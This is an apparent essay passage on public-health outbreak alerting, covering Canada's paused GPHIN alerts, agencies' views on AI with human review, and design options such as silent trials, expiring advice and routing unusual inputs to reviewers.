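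The panel could not settle the matter. The Tyee's *Why Canada So Late To Meet Pandemic Risk* (2021) quotes its interim finding that "some form of direction was given to pause the alert process". The panel also found that the required level of approval had risen and then fallen at least once, but it saw no documents showing who had asked for these changes or why.

The missing alert probably did Canada little harm. GPHIN's daily report of 31 December included two articles about Wuhan. By 1 January, the head of the agency and the chief public health officer had acted on the news, including by notifying ministers. Bloodworth and colleagues found no evidence that GPHIN could have detected the outbreak earlier. According to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, they said in their interim report that GPHIN's actions did not hinder the country's knowledge or response. Foreign subscribers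 did lose a warning, since they don't receive the daily report. However, ProMED, whose mailing list has nearly 80,000 subscribers, had already posted one.

The daily report was still an imperfect substitute for alerts. The auditors' witness said an alert "makes you pause, stop what you're doing, go investigate". The agency also never told subscribers it had changed the approval process. A foreign official who heard nothing from GPHIN in 2019 could reasonably have been reassured, although silence was now much weaker evidence of safety than before. Nobody knows which events the missing 20 to 60 alerts a year would have covered.

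If managers mainly wanted to know about alerts, the agency could have copied them in on each one. If they also wanted the power to stop a bad one, the agency could have sent every alert after an hour unless a manager objected. For a message as harmless as a link to an article, this veto rule is better than requiring approval, because the warning still goes out when the manager is busy.

The agency introduced a standard procedure for alerts in autumn 2020. Bloodworth and colleagues describe a lighter process in which analysts justify an alert verbally to the director of their office. According to openparliament.ca, an agency official later told parliament that the agency had streamlined its decisions about alerts.

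### Where health agencies stand now

Health agencies mostly support both faster detection and human review. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, found in exploratory research that AI can pull together scattered information about outbreaks faster than manual review can (*AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential*, 2026). It still considers human oversight essential before anyone uses such tools in real surveillance. Its brief on AI in disaster management likewise recommends testing under human control and adopting a tool only when it adds value.

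ECDC's *Preparations continue for rollout of new public health surveillance platform* (2026) describes Epi+, the EU disease control agency's next system for detecting and assessing threats. The platform is multilingual, and nine countries will pilot it in 2027. In November, 40 epidemiologists and technical experts attended a training course for it in Rome. *Six AI Frontiers as Global Public Good* (haokaitseng, 2026), a post based on a briefing to the Philippine health ministry, reports that AI agents are already in use across outbreak monitoring and calls human review indispensable.

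Down To Earth's *WHO pandemic hub aims to detect new outbreaks within 24 hours* (2026) reports that WHO's pandemic hub wants every country, by 2030, to be able to detect and understand a new threat within 24 hours of its appearance. The hub's plans include EIOS, which brings together more than 4,000 experts. In ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026), a WHO official says the time to detect outbreaks in Africa has fallen from seven days to two.

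The 24-hour target can still leave room for human review, which is seldom the slowest step. China's doctors and hospital staff confirm and report a case in under four hours. Patients can take days to reach a doctor, as with whooping cough in Romania. Removing human approval would save a few hours at most, while earlier signals from posts, searches or wastewater could save days.

Yang and colleagues require human approval before anyone acts on an agent's recommendation, yet they foresee "gradual autonomy as confidence in model performance grows." These positions are compatible if agents detect and sort signals on their own while humans approve measures such as closing markets. But Yang and colleagues do not make this distinction or say how much evidence would justify each increase in autonomy.

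For common diseases, the evidence could accumulate quickly. To show with 95% confidence that software makes a certain mistake in fewer than 1% of cases, an agency needs about 300 cases in a row without that mistake. The Yuhang system, with 38 signals a day, produces that many in eight days. For a new pandemic virus, an agency might wait decades for a handful of test cases. Good results on school outbreaks of stomach illness would be weak evidence of how the same software would handle an outbreak like the one in Wuhan.

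China's practice already varies in this way. In the Xiaoshan district of Hangzhou, parents report a child's absence through a phone app. If several linked cases have symptoms of an infectious disease, software automatically alerts the school doctor, the local health centre and disease control staff. It also uses the disease and the date it began to sort absent children into those who should stay at home and those who may return. Liu reports that schools readmit the second group. Readmitting a child by mistake could spread an infection through a class, but the decision follows a simple rule and a teacher can send the child home again.

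### Designs that need less approval

Between approving every warning and approving none, an operator has several options. Each catches different faults.

| Design | Faults it can catch | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Running silently beside existing systems | Overfitting, drift and frequent false alarms, if they occur during the trial | Failures in rare events, and effects of the warnings on behaviour |
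| Sending automatic alerts to experts only | Media effects and circular reporting, if the experts check an independent source | Outbreaks that trigger no alert |
| Giving advice that expires | Errors that new evidence reveals | The first wrong message, and errors repeated at each renewal |
| Withholding output when inputs look unfamiliar | Surges caused by news or by changes to a platform | Drift within the normal range |

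Google's live run of GFT in 2007–08 was close to a silent trial, and the model did well because nothing unusual happened that winter. A silent comparison is more useful if it continues after launch. An operator comparing GFT's estimates with CDC's figures could have suspected drift within a few months of August 2011. But a silent trial can't show how people will respond to warnings, because no one receives them.

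A false automatic alert to an expert does little harm, since it takes some of the expert's time but does not close a school. Automatic alerts also go out whether or not a manager is available, which avoids the problem GPHIN had. But an expert who gets dozens a day may develop alert fatigue.

Expiry limits how long people follow bad advice. If each of ArriveCAN's mistaken quarantine orders had lapsed after two days unless the software confirmed it against the border officers' correct records, the travellers would have spent at most two days in quarantine instead of 14. Expiry would not have helped if the software had renewed the orders from the app's own faulty field. Weekly advice based on GFT in January 2013 would likewise have expired and been reissued, because the estimates stayed too high for weeks.

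Withholding output has a serious drawback, since a new disease also produces unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that 10 weeks in 1,000 include an outbreak of a new disease, and that searches reach a record level in 9 of them. News stories push searches to a record in 20 of the other 990 weeks. Withholding output whenever searches set a record would suppress 20 false warnings and 9 real ones. The program could instead send those 29 cases to a reviewer, whose outside knowledge is most valuable in such weeks. The workload would be small, at about three cases every two years, and almost a third of them would be real.

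An operator can also have software choose what to check. *Harnessing the power of artificial intelligence for disease-surveillance purposes* (Tornimbene, Leiva Rioja and colleagues, 2025) describes how Greece used AI at its borders during the Covid-19 pandemic. The system classed arriving travellers as high risk, low risk or unknown, meaning it had too little information about them. Greece had few tests, so it gave priority to the high-risk and unknown groups. Testing the unknown group supplied new reference data, which improved later predictions.

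Approving each choice by hand would have been slow, and a wrong choice usually led to one unnecessary test. The test result showed whether the traveller was infected, so a reviewer did not need to check the choice first. The priority rule could miss infected travellers whom the system wrongly placed in the low-risk group. Testing a small random sample of that group would show how often this happened.
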